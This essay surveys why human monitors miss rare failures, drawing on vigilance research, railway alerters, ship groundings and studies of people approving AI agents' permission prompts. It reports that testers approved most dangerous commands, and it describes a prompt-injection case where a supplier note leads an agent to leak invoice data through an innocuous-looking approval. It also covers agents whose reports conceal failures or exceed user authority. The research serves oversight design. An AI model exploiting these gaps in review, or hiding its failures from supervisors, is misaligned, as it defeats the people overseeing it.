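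Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think that people give up the search too early, or press the "nothing there" key out of habit. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues that, at least in moving displays, the misses depend on how strongly an object must stand out before it gets attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering. If they are right, many misses have little to do with a stricter standard of evidence, because people whose minds have wandered barely take in the evidence.

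Rarity also matters when people look for several targets at once. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), the more common a target was, the better people performed on it. Someone supervising agents also has many kinds of failure to look for, and could miss a rare, serious one even if minor errors turn up every hour and keep them alert.

### Automation that has been reliable

A person can also miss failures because they have stopped checking. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people took part in four half-hour sessions of simulated flight. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the instruments for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. The participants had to catch the ones it missed.

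*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes such an experiment in detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some of the 24 participants, the computer always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For a third group, it switched between 14 and nine every ten minutes. All participants knew the computer was not fully reliable, and they had ten seconds to catch each malfunction it missed.

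The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but after that the group with the consistent computer caught significantly fewer of these malfunctions. After 40 minutes, the group with the varying computer was catching more than 80% of them. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group with the consistent computer improved but never caught up.

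Unlike the prevalence effect, this result depended on the computer's performance staying constant, not on how rare its malfunctions were. Among people with a consistent computer, some had two malfunctions to catch every ten minutes and others had seven, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. The subgroups were small, though, at about six people each.

Psychologists call this automation complacency. In the 1993 experiments, it occurred only when people had other tasks to do. People whose only task was to watch the instruments detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is worrying for anyone who supervises agents while doing other work.

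The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, but its experiment tested reliability only up to 87.5%. Bailey and Scerbo later tested more reliable systems and reported in 2007 that people monitored worse as reliability rose. Similarly, Marinakos and colleagues cite a review of three adaptive cruise control studies in which drivers hit other vehicles more often when the system failed than when they were driving manually.

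The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because a missed failure does not prove that anyone was negligent. Senders's sampling theory implies that a person watching several instruments should seldom look at one that seldom needs attention, so they will miss some brief failures even if they divide their time perfectly. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. The objection is a good one, and it makes the problem harder. If the misses come from a sensible division of attention, telling people to be more careful will only move the misses to another instrument.

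### Thirty-four hours on the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

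The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. Within about an hour, the cable came off its GPS antenna. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off course, while the map on the console showed it on track.

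By the NTSB's count, the crew did not notice the failure for more than 34 hours. Three officers took turns, with four hours on watch and eight off, so the failure persisted through nine successive watches. The investigators ruled out fatigue. The vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation, since a different officer took over at each change of watch and could have noticed the two abbreviations on arrival.

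The officers checked the ship's position every hour by marking it on a paper chart, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. They concluded that the officers had not been deliberately comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions.

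The crew also relied on an alarm that had usually sounded when GPS reception was poor. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions agreed and the alarm could not sound. A depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

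On the last evening the crew had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where the map predicted one and took it for the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably one marking a wreck well to the west. The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in those lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer only acknowledged the reports and did not act on them.

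By then the second officer had the evidence, but he discounted it. The GPS had been dependable for three and a half years, and he would have been hard to persuade that it was wrong. The investigators also blamed poor training and the design of the equipment, so complacency was not the only cause, and we can't tell from a single accident how often such things happen. The autopilot's manual had warned that an officer overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and it suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

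### What helps, and by how much

Breaks are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their initial performance. At most, breaks can prevent the whole decrement, which was about ten percentage points in Mackworth's test and 11 in the train simulator. Training seems less promising. In a simulator experiment, three hours of training in sustained attention had no significant effect on locomotive engineers by any measure.

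Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents. That should reduce tiredness, but the *Royal Majesty* changed its officer of the watch every four hours, and each new officer trusted the same receiver. Rotation can also pass on a mistake. At the handover, the chief officer did not mention that he had not seen the buoy with his own eyes. A new supervisor is more likely to help if they check something their predecessor did not.

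The prevalence effect has proved harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) summarizes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It alternated short bursts, in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right, with ordinary stretches without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as would happen if searchers had shifted their criterion and become more willing to report a target. Forcing searchers to slow down did not increase detection, which suggests that haste is not the main problem.

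An organization can test its reviewers by mixing harmless fake failures into the real material, as airports do when their scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* offers such tests as a remedy for people's tendency to miss rare targets, which it calls stubborn. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same case.

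Wolfe's figures suggest that using test failures to raise the share of targets from 1% to 50% would reduce the miss rate by at most 23 percentage points. In the invented shift, adding just 46 test failures would raise the share of apparently dangerous actions to 1%, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take less than eight minutes. But Wolfe's searchers still missed 30% of targets when the share was 1%.

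Test failures are more clearly useful for measuring how many failures a monitor catches. If the true catch rate is 70%, about 80 tests will measure it to within ten percentage points, which takes two shifts at 46 tests a day. Without tests, an employer may never learn about the failures that the monitor misses. But if the test failures are cruder than real ones, or if monitors learn to recognize them, the measured catch rate will be too high.

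Accurate feedback can work against the monitor because, when 1,999 actions in 2,000 are harmless, it mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation and misleading feedback both help, but an employer could hardly keep deceiving its staff about their performance. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found a benefit from rewards. Paying people for each failure they catch also gives them a reason to raise false alarms, so a reward scheme needs to count false alarms as well as catches.

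The most direct remedy for complacency is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved monitoring, whether the timing depended on a preset model or on the person's own performance. Someone supervising agents would similarly do some of their work by hand, which would take up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

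### Agents that fail once in thousands of actions

Few of these experiments involved failures as rare as those in the invented shift.

| Setting | How often a target appeared |
|---|---|
| Mackworth's pointer | Every 2.5 minutes |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, malfunctions left to the person (1992) | 2 or 7 every ten minutes |
| Marinakos and colleagues | About every 22 minutes |
| Wolfe's rare targets | 1 image in 100 |
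| Breast cancer in Australia, by incidence | About 1 in 870 |
| The invented shift | 1 action in 2,000, or every 200 minutes |

Experiments with realistic failure rates are hard to run because they take so long. At 2.4 dangerous actions per shift, a researcher would need about 33 shifts to observe how people respond to 80 of them. Researchers therefore make failures more common, which changes how people respond. Catch rates from these experiments are probably too high for agents that fail less often.

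The criterion shift is the effect most likely to carry over to supervising AI agents. It appears with pictures, gauges and road hazards, among novices and experts, and the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on what the target is. The vigilance decrement should affect people who watch agents continuously. It is less clear whether it should affect people who answer permission prompts, since a prompt stays open until they answer. Their catch rate also falls over a coding session, but that could be partly habituation, a weaker response to a signal after many repetitions.

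Complacency seems likely as well, because people often supervise agents while doing something else. They can also easily make the mistake that the officers made with their chart. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures, and that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do. A supervisor who checks the agent's report against its plan is comparing two documents from the same source. A test that the agent did not write, or a log that it cannot edit, would be a more independent check, as Loran-C could have been for the *Royal Majesty*.

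The experiments also don't test how well people notice unfamiliar failures, and unfamiliarity may matter more than rarity. The people in the train simulator had practised with both equipment failures before the first trip, and Wolfe's searchers knew their targets. An agent can fail in a way nobody has described to its supervisor, who then has to recognize a dangerous action without having seen one like it.

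## What railway alerters show about habitual acknowledgement

Railways have long worried about drivers falling asleep, since a person driving alone at night may have almost nothing to do for an hour at a time. Many cabs therefore have an alerter, a device that requires a response at intervals and brakes the train if none comes. Drivers may answer it more than a thousand times in a shift, so decades of use can show how well an acknowledgement indicates alertness once it has become a habit.

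Repetition can weaken a driver's response through habituation. It can also make the response automatic, so that the driver still reacts promptly but no longer thinks about it. An experiment that looks for weakening can easily miss this second change.

### One cycle of an alerter

The older deadman's handle had to stay pressed down, but *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) notes that a dead body or any heavy enough object could hold it there. The German railways' SIFA (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit) therefore requires the driver to hold down a foot pedal or one of several hand controls and release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. In the 1983 version, a lamp came on after 30 seconds without a release, a horn also sounded after 32.5 seconds, and the train braked after 35. Letting go for more than five seconds also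 braked the train.

US alerters leave the driver's hands and feet free. A timer runs, and the driver restarts it by pressing a button or by working the train's ordinary controls. FindLaw reproduces the federal rule as it stood in January 2025. It applies to lead locomotives that run faster than 25 mph, apart from those under separate rules for passenger trains. Six actions can restart the timer: moving the throttle, the dynamic brake handle or the automatic brake valve, sounding the horn or the bell, and releasing the locomotive's own brake. At least three of the six must work at any time. If the driver does none of them, an alarm sounds after T seconds, give or take ten, where v is the speed in miles per hour:

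T = 2400 / v

At 60 mph the alarm sounds 40 seconds after the last reset, and at 30 mph it sounds after 80 seconds. The train travels two-thirds of a mile in both cases. Below 20 mph, the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds. Locomotives that entered service after June 2013 must also show a light at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still does nothing, the brakes come on automatically, which railways call a penalty application.

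The table gives the time since the last reset at each stage. The last column is for the locomotive in a 1990 collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia.

| Stage | German SIFA, 1983 | US rule, at 60 mph | Sugar Valley locomotive, 3 to 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 seconds | 35 seconds or earlier | 60 seconds |
| Horn or alarm | 32.5 seconds | About 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Brakes | 35 seconds | Not specified | 87 to 90 seconds |

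### What a reset proves

An alerter works as an interlock when the driver has died, fainted or left the cab, and stops the train. It does nothing about a driver who is present but has misread a signal. A reset proves that somebody moved a control within the last minute or so, but not that they saw the last signal, understood it, or moved the right control. Opening the throttle towards a red signal restarts the timer just as braking does. Similarly, a click on a permission prompt doesn't prove that the person read or understood the request.

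Counting ordinary control movements as resets makes sense, because a driver busy slowing for a speed limit shouldn't have to reach for a button as well. But as more actions restart the timer, each restart becomes weaker evidence that the driver is alert. On some locomotives, the timer could restart even if nobody had moved.

At about 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and collided head-on with another train. The first train's locomotive had a horn sequencer, which automatically sounds the long-long-short-long pattern for level crossings. NTSB investigators found that the sequencer had prevented the alerter from operating. In *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US railway safety, warned that resetting an alerter without direct action by the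 engineer delays its protection and could have serious consequences. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* later gave the agency's inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the timer.

### Working the pedal between spells of sleep

Peter and colleagues doubted that operating the SIFA showed that a driver was alert. Its signals are loud, unmistakable and evenly spaced, unlike the faint, irregular ones psychologists use to test vigilance. A large earlier survey of German drivers had found that the horn seldom sounded in everyday service and that forced braking was extremely rare. This could mean that drivers stayed alert, or that they could work the pedal even when drowsy.

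The researchers first interviewed about 50 drivers informally. Drivers said that deep sleep was rare in the cab but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, begun to snore or let their heads drop, but still released the pedal several times before the horn first sounded. New drivers took a couple of days to work the pedal "instinctively" and several months for it to become second nature. Most drivers released it steadily every 10 to 20 seconds without waiting for the lamp, even while concentrating on something else.

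In a laboratory experiment designed to last 160 minutes, volunteers sat in a dark, silent room with their eyes closed and did nothing but work a SIFA pedal while electrodes recorded their brain waves. One recording showed a volunteer's drowsiness deepening into light sleep, yet the volunteer kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. In another recording, light sleep continued through the lamp signal and into the start of the horn, which then woke the volunteer.

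The recordings also show that the volunteers woke just enough to work the pedal. Shortly before an unprompted release, their brain waves sped up as they do when a person wakes, and afterwards often slowed again within seconds. Peter and colleagues judged that a suitable reaction to anything unexpected would have been extremely improbable between releases.

This is good evidence that people can keep responding regularly while close to sleep, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Peter and colleagues published sample recordings without saying how many people showed the pattern, which they left for a later study. The volunteers included the researchers themselves, and a silent room is far more likely to make people sleepy than a cab with signals to read. However, their experiments on real roads had similar results. People who drove a car along monotonous routes at night drove noticeably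 worse as they tired, but kept up with a simulated SIFA, even without training.

### Two collisions at night

At about 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past a stop signal near Sugar Valley and hit an oncoming train. Three of the seven crew members died. The driver had been awake for more than 17 hours and could only suppose that he had nodded off. The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) concluded that he could have cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep, based on a sleep researcher's account of how sleepers can respond to a familiar signal without fully waking. The alerter's flickering light was bright enough to see through closed eyelids, and touching a switch would have reset the timer.

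By the NTSB's own figures, the alerter light may never have come on. The driver last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the point of collision, at about 26 mph, which restarted the 60-second wait before the light. He applied the emergency brake 361 feet before that point, which he would have reached in about 55 seconds at that speed, so the light was probably not yet due. The margin is small, and an error of 200 feet in the 2,500-foot figure would change that conclusion, but the accident is still weak evidence that drivers cancel alerters in their sleep.

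It is better evidence of how brief a fatal lapse can be. The driver testified he had called out the stop signal to the conductor, who repeated it back. When investigators later tested the view from the same type of locomotive, crews could see the signal from 1,385 feet, about 35 seconds away at the train's speed. If his memory was right, he read the signal correctly and passed it roughly half a minute later. A lapse that short fits within a single alerter cycle. The spoken acknowledgement also failed to keep him from passing the signal, even though both he and the conductor had made it correctly.

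A collision at Macdona, Texas, makes a stronger case for automatic responses. At about 5:03 a.m. on 28 June 2004, a Union Pacific freight train travelling at 44 mph passed a stop signal and struck the middle of another train, which was leaving the main line for a siding. Chlorine from a punctured tank car killed the conductor and two people in a nearby house. The driver had no memory of the trip, so the NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23* (2006) uses the train's event recorder to reconstruct the last minutes before the collision.

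The driver passed a signal that required him to slow to 30 mph and prepare to stop, but he continued at about 45. Over the next two minutes he eased the throttle. He also sounded the horn three times, as he later told investigators he always did on leaving that curve, to warn anyone near the track. He then met the other train's locomotive on the siding and did not dim his headlight, although the rules required it. He made one more small throttle adjustment 25 seconds before the crash.

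These movements kept the alerter silent. Under today's formula, a US alerter would wait 55 seconds at 44 mph, so it would not have sounded in those last 25 seconds either. The investigators concluded that the driver had probably been falling asleep. They described working the controls and the alerter as "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses" that need much less thought than interpreting a signal. Nobody measured his brain waves, so this is an inference. But it fits the recorder data and the German recordings, and explains why he could perform a local routine at the right place without reacting to a train in front of him.

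Neither accident shows how often alerters fail. Investigators study trips that end in a collision, not those on which the alerter wakes the driver in time. If alerters woke 95 of every 100 drivers who dozed off and the other five crashed, investigators would examine only the five failures. To estimate a catch rate, someone would also have to count the drivers who were woken. Because investigators know how the trip ended, they are also tempted to read each small throttle movement as a sign of sleep.

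### A finger on the button

Drivers can also acknowledge warnings automatically when they are wide awake. In 2004 Pasquini, Rizzo and Save studied a case on the Italian railways in which a driver passed a stop signal despite pressing a button to acknowledge an audible warning. According to a summary of their study in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), the warnings were usually uninformative or inaccurate. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button to silence the next warning as soon as it sounded, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning.

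Those drivers still responded, probably faster than anyone who read the display first. Pressing the button rewarded them by ending an irritating noise, whether or not they had understood the message. British drivers also have a cab warning that they cancel by hand.

Habitual acknowledgement was more dangerous with the Italian button than with an alerter, because the Italian warning contained information about the line ahead. Drivers who acknowledged it automatically lost that information, whereas a driver who answers an alerter without thinking misses nothing about the line. The Italian drivers' habit was understandable, because most of the warnings gave them nothing useful, but it led them to silence the important warnings too.

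### The simulator study that found no habituation

Ozdemir and colleagues tried to detect habituation directly in a pilot study for the Federal Railroad Administration. Nine experienced drivers each spent four to six hours in a full-size locomotive simulator, driving a freight train over the same 300-mile route. The researchers treated the first driver as a trial run and analysed data from the other eight, including more than 40 hours of video.

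The method relied on a known property of habituation. If someone has stopped reacting to a repeated sound, an unfamiliar sound should briefly restore their reaction to it. The researchers played two new tones at intervals and asked the drivers to press a spare button whenever they heard one. They expected drivers to answer the ordinary alerter more and more slowly, then faster again after a new tone.

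Drivers did not become slower to answer a tone as they heard it more often. They took an average of 3.75 seconds to answer the first alerter after the tone changed and 3.52 seconds to answer the last one before it changed again. The difference is not statistically significant, and habituation would have made the later responses slower. The drivers answered every alerter before it braked the train.

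They also responded to most of the new tones:

| Sound | Times played | Answered within 15 seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new tone | 29 | 25 | 86.2% |
| Second new tone | 39 | 34 | 87.2% |
| Reminder tone from a researcher's laptop | 89 | 49 | 55.1% |
| All | 157 | 108 | 68.8% |

The reminder tone was meant only to tell the researcher when to act as the train dispatcher. The drivers could hear it over the radio and began to answer it, so the researchers counted it as a third new tone. The low figure for it is weak evidence about attention, since nobody had intended the drivers to answer.

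The 86% and 87% hit rates also don't measure habituation, because the drivers had never heard these tones before. Even though they were alert and had been told to listen for the tones, they missed about one in eight. Video showed that in nearly all of these misses the driver was busy with something else, such as sounding the horn or writing down an order. The drivers also pressed the button 66 times for other sounds, four of them because of mistakes by the researchers, so the hit rates alone overstate how well they recognized the new tones.

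The study could hardly have found habituation to the alerter even if the drivers had it. They averaged 17.5 years of experience, so any decline in their response to alerters had probably happened long before the study. During the analysed part of the run, each driver used the button to answer the alerter between 16 and 49 times, with an average of 36. A German driver who releases the SIFA pedal every 10 to 20 seconds does so 36 times in 6 to 12 minutes. Each driver also heard about 20 new or accidental tones, each of which may have interrupted any developing habituation.

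The setting also made habitual acknowledgement less likely. The drivers were on an unfamiliar route, under rules many did not normally use, with strangers watching. Two said they were, if anything, more attentive than at work. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the study on real locomotives, with drivers on their usual routes.

Even a longer study could not distinguish close attention from long practice if it measured only response times. The simulator's alerter began with a silent five-second countdown on the screen, and the researchers timed responses from the start of the countdown. The average was under four seconds, which suggests that drivers usually pressed the button before the alarm made any sound. The Italian drivers with a finger on the button would have done very well on this measure. To tell attention from practice, an experimenter would have to check what the driver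 knew when pressing the button, for example by asking what the last signal had been.

The pilot study therefore gives some reason to think that experienced drivers keep answering alerters over a few hours, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they answer without thinking.

### Asking for more than a press

After Sugar Valley, the NTSB urged the railway industry to research an alerter that a driver could cancel only with a "cognitive" response, such as a small mental task. In its formal recommendation to the Federal Railroad Administration, R-91-26, it asked the agency only to explore what an optimum alerter would be like. The investigators had no trial of a cognitive alerter to draw on.

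A mental task would probably stop a sleeping driver from resetting the timer, but it would also interfere with driving. With one five-second task a minute, a driver would spend 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift on them, and would often be doing one when a signal came into view. The same investigators noted that drivers had often tampered with earlier alerters because they were intrusive or interfered with the work. An easy task would interfere less, but drivers could soon do it with little thought.

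The content of the task also matters. A driver who can add two numbers is awake but may have missed the last signal, so a question about that signal would be a better test. But the driver at Sugar Valley had already passed that test by calling out the stop signal, and half a minute later his answer was out of date.

A camera can monitor a driver without interrupting them. It could be used to warn a driver whose eyes close or, if connected to the brakes, to stop the train. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a single fixed camera on nine passenger-train drivers in the same simulator laboratory. Five of the nine also wore eye-tracking glasses. The drivers made a night-time run of about two hours in each direction, which the researchers had designed to be as dull as possible.

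The camera recorded 39 occasions when a driver's eyes seemed to stay closed for more than five seconds, and five when they seemed to stay closed for more than ten. An alerter would not register a five-second closure, so the approach has promise. But the camera lost track of one driver's face for almost four and a half minutes, long enough for a train at 80 mph to cover nearly six miles. It did worst when drivers leaned back or stood up, which they tend to do when they are tired and trying to stay awake. It also could not distinguish a driver who had moved out of view from one who had collapsed.

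Its measurements of where drivers were looking were less reliable still. It reported 64 spells of more than ten seconds in which a driver was not watching the track, 58 of them among the five drivers who wore the glasses. The researchers suspect that the infrared lights on the two systems interfered with each other, so many of these spells may not have been real. The glasses also failed to detect either of one driver's pupils for nearly five minutes, and after slipping on another driver's face they reported that the eyes had been closed for more than three minutes.

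Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for real cabs. More cameras might solve the tracking problem, but at a higher cost. If the brakes depended on such a system, each false report could stop a train and give drivers a new reason to want it switched off. Even a perfect camera would show only where drivers were looking and not what they had understood.

### Watch alarms on ships

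Ships have a slower version of the alerter. From 2011 the International Maritime Organization phased in a requirement for a bridge watch alarm, which the officer on watch has to reset at an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light comes on, followed 15 seconds later by an alarm on the bridge. After another 15 seconds an alarm sounds in the quarters of the captain or a backup officer, and later it reaches other crew members.

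The watch alarm is a warning, not an interlock, because it does not stop the ship. It improves on a simple buzzer by eventually waking a second person, who has not spent the night pressing the reset button. The long interval makes the button less of a nuisance but leaves more time for something to go wrong. At 12 knots, a ship travels 2.4 nautical miles in 12 minutes.

The alarm also works only if it is switched on. In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off the Farne Islands in north-east England after the officer on watch fell asleep. In October 2017 the *Ruyter* ran aground on Rathlin Island, Northern Ireland, after the captain, who was keeping watch alone, left the bridge. British investigators found that the watch alarm was off on both ships. It is designed for these two situations and would probably have brought someone to the bridge in each case. As with the trains, accident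 reports don't include the ships where the alarm worked, so we can't tell from these groundings how often crews disable it.

A working watch alarm would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*, because its officers were awake and on the bridge throughout. They would have pressed the button every few minutes while the ship kept heading towards Nantucket.

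## How people answer permission prompts from AI agents

Unlike a driver answering an alerter, a person answering a permission prompt has to judge an action, and they can take their time because the agent waits. In an experiment with more than a thousand testers, people still approved about six of every seven dangerous commands.

### What a prompt shows and leaves out

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user can approve or refuse the action, tell the agent not to ask again, or approve it and let a classifier handle later requests. The classifier is now the default on every plan, so most users see routine prompts only if they choose manual mode.

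How many prompts a person gets depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it needs no permission. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. At that rate, the 4,800 actions in the invented shift would produce about 350 prompts.

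For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance. They concluded that users often had to choose between many prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could not see into or control much.

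A prompt can also leave out what the person needs to know. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command whose effect depends on a file in the project. The person sees the same prompt whether the command will delete only files that the computer can regenerate or the source code and its history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` also looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

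Sometimes a permission prompt looks safe because the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal, so someone could read the whole prompt and still let the data out.

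### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic avoided this difficulty in its August 2026 experiment by using commands that were clearly dangerous as written. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

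The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Railways feared that drivers would acknowledge alerters out of habit, and the decline resembles this. But the decline explains only a small part of the misses. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved five out of six dangerous commands, so if rest breaks undid the whole decline, the catch rate would still be only 17%.

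We can roughly estimate how much of the problem was reluctance to refuse. Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, but ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.8 and their criterion, c, about 1.5, which means they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and reluctant to refuse. If they refused only one harmless command in 200, d′ rises to about 1.5 and c to 1.8. Under both assumptions they needed a lot of evidence before refusing, but their estimated sensitivity is nearly twice as high under the second. Training might therefore help a great deal or very little, depending on how often the testers refused harmless commands.

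### What the person adds to the classifier

An employer might keep both checks and run only the commands that both the person and the classifier allow. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
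|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The person therefore stopped one extra command for every 175 dangerous ones. If C is the classifier's catch rate and h is the person's catch rate among the commands that the classifier misses, the joint catch rate is

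C + (1 − C) × h = 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896

This formula does not include the person's overall catch rate. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6. If each tester's command counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of different commands, and if many testers saw the same few, one or two awkward commands could explain the gap.

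The most likely explanation is that some commands look less dangerous to both people and classifiers, which makes each less likely to catch what the other misses. But the low human catch rate matters more than this overlap, since even 16 independent catches would have raised the joint rate only to 90.5%.

The testers also didn't know that a classifier was judging the same commands. A person who knew might check less carefully, as people do with other reliable automation. But someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might check them better than the testers did.

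### How far the result carries over

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows better which files matter. I expect that developer to do better than 13.6%, though there is some evidence that high stakes are not enough.

 

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

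Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while making the classifier the default. Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

The classifier's 89% depends heavily on which commands are tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. The article also calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. When requests left the limits of the task unclear, the classifier missed more than half of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, according to independent tests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit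 Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

None of this makes the human result look better. The dangerous commands were meant to be easy to recognize, and people would probably catch even fewer if the commands were ambiguous.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of actions if one in 2,000 were dangerous. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't approve out of boredom, approved 99% of requests (713 of 720) in the sample that Trębacz and colleagues describe.

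Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Plans probably deserve rejection far more often than single commands do, because a plan covers the whole task and a user can reject it simply because they prefer another approach. The 39% rate shows that people read plans closely enough to have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

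Many users no longer see some prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports. The burden of reviewing actions played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically. People can't catch anything in prompts they never see, so the experiment's 13.6% catch rate overstates the protection these users get.

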